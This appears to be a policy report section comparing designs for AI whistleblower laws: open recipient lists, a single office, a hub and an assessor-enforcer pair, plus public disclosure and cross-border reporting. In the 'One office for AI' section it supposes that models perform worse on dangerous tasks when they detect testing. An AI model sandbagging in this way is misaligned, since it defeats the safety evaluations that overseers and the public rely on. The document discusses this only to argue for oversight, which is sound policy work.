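No existing recipient can give the evaluator everything she needs. CAISI could understand her transcripts, California's attorney general could demand the company's records, and a congressional committee could draft a law to deal with the danger. Her choice of recipient also affects whether her employer can legally fire her. Lawmakers could leave that choice to insiders by protecting reports to a long list of recipients. They could instead create a single office for AI, a hub that passes reports to other agencies, or a pair of institutions, one to assess the danger and the other to act on it.

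### An open list of recipients

The main federal proposals let the insider choose. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, would protect reports to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect reports to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate, so an insider who told only a manager would still be protected, unlike Paul Somers.

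An insider could report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Anyone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

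An open list is most useful when one of the recipients has a conflict of interest. If the evaluator's chief executive were advising the Commerce Secretary, an insider could report to the Justice Department or a senator instead, so no single official could suppress the report.

But the Act gives insiders rights without specifying which office should receive their reports. It creates no hotline or secure way to deliver evidence, and it doesn't require recipients to reply. The evaluator would have to work out who in a Justice Department of more than 100,000 people could interpret a biological test, which a good recipient would do for her.

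Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose amendments in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* and object to the phrase about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that an insider would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could cite almost any response as a defence. The evaluator's managers thanked her and changed nothing, which looks clearly inadequate. She would have a harder case if they had set up a working group that met once a month while staff kept using the model. The problem is less serious because she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, but deleting the phrase would remove the problem entirely.

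The same amendments would cover violations of state AI laws and add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. Without these changes, an employee who told California's attorney general that a company had broken its safety framework might be protected only by state law.

### The federal bills in December 2026

None of these protections is law yet. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor showed no action on the Senate bill in the year after it went to committee. Sayidali and colleagues consider the June amendment to the defence bill the proposal's best chance of a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. The Senate does not appear to have voted on the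 whistleblower amendment.

Section 113 of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has almost the same list of recipients but a narrower definition of what insiders can report. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers violations of federal law but does not mention dangers. However, the section also protects any lawful disclosure covered by the whistleblower statute for federal employees, which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

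The evaluator in version B, whose company has broken no clear law, could argue that this reference protects her. Her company could reply that she is not a federal employee, and that the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. She might not learn which reading was right until after she lost her job.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. If a court decided that those laws included SB 53's whistleblower provisions, the evaluator would lose a fairly clear state protection and gain a doubtful federal one. New York's whistleblower law would probably survive because it applies to every industry.

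| Proposal | Protects reports of a danger when no law is broken | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | In a Senate committee since May 2025 |
| Defence-bill amendment | Yes | Filed in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Unclear | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No whistleblower section | Sent to House committees in July; sponsor announced a revision in November |

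In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### One office for AI

Beri and Baker wrote their 30 case studies to inform a dedicated AI whistleblower office. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before California passed SB 53, recommends that any federal bill create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office. Congress has often done this in transport by telling an agency to set up a process for reporting security problems.

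LawAI expects that a designated office would make reporting easier and assure insiders that their information will reach people equipped to deal with it. It suggests choosing an agency that already handles sensitive AI information securely. At the time, it considered the Bureau of Industry and Security the natural choice if developers continued to report to the government through that bureau.

A single office could also notice patterns that scattered recipients would miss. Suppose insiders at three companies each discover that a model performs worse on dangerous tasks when it can tell it is being tested. If they could choose where to report, one might write to the SEC, another to a senator and the third to a state attorney general, and each recipient might treat its report as an isolated case. An office that received all three would have reason to suspect that the companies' safety tests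 were unreliable.

Specialists are scarce, so it also makes sense to put them in one place. A single biologist with a security clearance could read every report about biological weapons, whereas few state attorneys general could justify hiring one.

If one office received every report, its failings would affect all of them. Its head might want to protect the industry, a president might dismiss a head who didn't, or its staff might be slow. Insiders would then know where to report but have no good reason to do so.

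LawAI raises the possibility of protecting only reports made through the designated channel, which would reassure companies about their trade secrets. This rule would make a bad office much more harmful, because insiders who went around it would lose protection. It would also punish people for innocent mistakes, such as sending a report about a dangerous model to the FBI.

### A hub that passes reports on

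*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposes a clearing house for information about AI abilities that have both legitimate and harmful uses. People who discover such an ability, called "finders", would report it to a coordinator. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger or prepare for it. Security researchers report software flaws in a similar way, often through a coordinating body that passes the report to someone who can fix the flaw.

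This design would be especially useful in version B because even if no agency can make the company stop using the model, others can reduce the harm it might cause. A hub could warn health officials about the kind of pathogen involved and ask companies that make synthetic DNA to watch for suspicious orders. Neither group would need to know which company had built the model or who had reported it.

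However, a system built for cooperation needs changes before it can protect an insider. When someone reports a software flaw, the coordinator normally tells the company that made the product. In the evaluator's case, that company is her employer and already knows about the danger. A hub for insiders would need to keep the source's name separate from the evidence and, except in an emergency, get her consent before contacting the company.

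A hub also adds a step where a report can get lost. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI's national tip line that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school. The caller had chosen a sensible recipient, but staff did not pass the warning to the FBI's Miami office, which could have investigated. Less than six weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida.

The US Office of Special Counsel already works somewhat like a hub for federal employees. It has 45 days to decide whether a disclosure is likely to be right. If so, the head of the agency concerned must investigate and normally report back within 60 days. The employee can comment on the agency's findings before the Special Counsel sends them to the president and Congress.

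An AI hub should copy the right to comment, which would let an evaluator point out that the company had shown investigators a safer version of the model. The timetable of 45 days plus 60 would be much too slow, because the evaluator's colleagues could use the model for three and a half months before anyone outside the company reached a conclusion.

### One body to assess, another to act

The fourth design gives the technical work to one body and the decision to another. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses a version of this design. It would require the largest developers to hire a private verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

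The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example to monitor a significant change in risk.

This could work very well for the evaluator. She would write to the Under Secretary, who would order an extra assessment without saying why. The verifier would repeat her test with full access to the company's records, and within days of the result the Secretary could stop staff from using the model. The Secretary would not have to understand the transcripts, because the science would be judged by people who did not have to worry about politics.

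Yet the Secretary could also do nothing. The July bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary but not to follow the advice, and it would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary did not act on its findings, a technical body would be in the same position as David Graham's office at the FDA. One remedy would be to require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within ten days and send a copy to Congress.

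A smaller company could also train a frontier model without an assessor, because the bill would require one only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. These details may change in the revised bill.

The July bill has no whistleblower protections, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would provide much of what is missing. The Under Secretary would presumably count as a regulatory official under that act, so it would protect the evaluator's report, though it might not protect a conversation with the private verifier.

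### Lost reports, leaks and wrong doors

| Problem | Open list | Single office | Hub | Assessor and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or duplicate reports | Each recipient may assume that another is acting | Few duplicates, but nobody catches a missed report | Report may stall on its way to an agency | Enforcer may ignore the assessment |
| Captured recipient | Insider can go elsewhere | Affects every report | Hub may hold back or misdirect reports | Either body can block action |
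| Hazardous details | May end up in many offices | Stay in one place | Hub can send out summaries | Enforcer can rely on the assessor's conclusions |
| Wrong door | Small risk if the list is broad | Large risk if the law protects only that channel | Small risk if agencies can forward reports to the hub | Insider may contact the body that the law leaves out |

Reporting to several authorities can raise the chance that at least one recognises the danger, but it also raises the chance of a leak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one insider reports to a specialist office with a 90% chance of recognising a serious danger and a 5% chance of leaking the details. Another insider reports to three general authorities, each with a 60% chance of recognising the danger and the same 5% chance of a leak. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one authority recognises the danger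 is 94% (1 − 0.4³), slightly better than the specialist office. But the chance of at least one leak is 14% (1 − 0.95³), almost three times as high.

The 94% is also optimistic, because it holds only if the three authorities judge independently. If none of them employs a biologist, they will probably all miss the same thing. Each might also leave the work to the other two.

Duplicate reports waste time when offices do not know about one another's inquiries, as when two SEC teams examined Madoff at the same time. But reports from different people can be valuable, because a second insider can confirm what the first one said. A shared register could help agencies tell repeat reports from independent ones. It would list the case number, company, type of danger and date, but no names or transcripts. An insider who wrote to a second office could quote the case number.

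Any of the four designs could keep hazardous details in one place. Every recipient could accept a short summary and send the insider to a single secure site to deliver the evidence. Officials from other agencies would go there to read it, as members of Congress do with some classified documents. This would take more effort than sending an email, but an office that received only a handful of reports a year could manage it.

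A secure site does not help if the office receiving the reports has been captured. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the Special Counsel, without giving any of the reasons the statute requires. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit after an appeals court allowed the dismissal to take effect. Federal employees could still take their disclosures to Congress or an inspector general. The head of an AI office in the executive branch would be just as easy to remove, so insiders would need a protected alternative outside the president's control.

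The problem of reports reaching the wrong office is the easiest to solve. Under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, an authority that receives a report it cannot deal with must pass it securely to the right one and tell the insider it has done so. If a report reaches the wrong official within an authority, that official must forward it promptly without revealing who sent it. An American law could add a deadline, such as the five days that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff to forward an allegation.

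A legislature can create one well-equipped office and still protect people who write to any public body they reasonably think is responsible. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets insiders disclose trade secrets to officials when they suspect a violation of the law. Companies might object that the broader protection would spread their secrets among too many officials, but the additional risk would come mainly from reports of dangers that break no law.

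### Going public as a last resort

Every official channel can fail, and two papers from July 2026 disagree about whether American law should then protect an insider who goes to the press. In their best-practice guide, Ganz and Koch acknowledge that international standards protect public disclosure when a danger is urgent or authorities persistently fail to act, but they do not recommend this protection for the United States because it would be unprecedented. They do recommend it in the amendments they wrote with Gitau and colleagues. The guide is for legislatures in general and the amendments are for one bill, but neither paper explains why the recommendations differ.

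The amendments would protect an insider who goes public in any of these situations:

- she has reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that reporting through other channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or hidden evidence.

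The protection for public disclosure would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that without a clause protecting public disclosure, insiders must keep to official channels, even when those channels plainly do not work, or lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while their staff could still warn the public.

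Federal law already protects some public disclosures by government staff, so the lack of precedent is a weaker objection than the guide suggests, though it may hold for most private employees. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency was cancelling overnight missions shortly after a warning about hijackings. He complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed its decision. It later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency's secrecy regulations did not remove his protection as a whistleblower.

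MacLean's information was useful to the public and lost most of its value to an attacker once the flights resumed, but information about a dangerous model may stay dangerous for years. LawAI warns that protecting public disclosure too broadly could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a harmful capability. The exclusion for classified information would probably not cover the evaluator's transcripts.

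The conditions are also looser than "last resort" implies. Under the first, the evaluator could go to the press after telling only her managers. The third might cover a large share of insiders, since many of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample doubted that anyone would act. A court would still ask whether that doubt was reasonable, but it would be hard to call it unreasonable if authorities publish nothing about how they handle reports.

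A narrower clause could require insiders to report to an outside authority first, unless the danger is imminent, and set a fixed deadline like the EU's three months. It could protect describing the danger but not publishing instructions or any technical secrets that the public does not need.

Such a clause might also improve the official channels. An agency that knows an insider can legally go to the press after three months has a strong reason to answer her before then.

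### Confidential advice before reporting

An insider who is unsure whether a result is dangerous may want advice before choosing a recipient. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information. The insiders help select the experts. The evaluator might ask what success rate on a certain kind of biological test would worry a specialist. The answer could help her decide whether to report, but the expert could not check her work without seeing the transcripts.

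A lawyer can see more. In version A, where the company has published a false safety statement, the Defend Trade Secrets Act would probably let the evaluator show a lawyer the evidence. In version B, her legal protection would be weaker, as it would be if she went to an official. If the lawyer needed a biologist to interpret the result, it would be safer for the lawyer to hire the biologist than for the evaluator to approach one, because legal privilege may then cover what the biologist learns.

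The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not list lawyers or technical advisers among the recipients of protected disclosures. Congress could add a clause that protects confidential requests for advice about whether and how to report. The OpenAI firings show why some insiders might want that protection.

### Reporting across borders

An international channel would be most useful to an insider whose own government was running or protecting the dangerous project. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten ways to detect violations of an international AI agreement. An engineer might know about a secret training run that satellite images and energy records would not reveal.

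An international body would need a treaty before it could do much with a report. Even under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, only a member state can request a challenge inspection, so a chemist with evidence of a violation must first persuade a government to request one. A treaty on AI could let its inspectors consider reports directly from individuals and require member states to protect the people who send them.

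The insider's own government might still call the report espionage. Few engineers would take that risk unless another country had agreed in advance to give them and their families somewhere to live.
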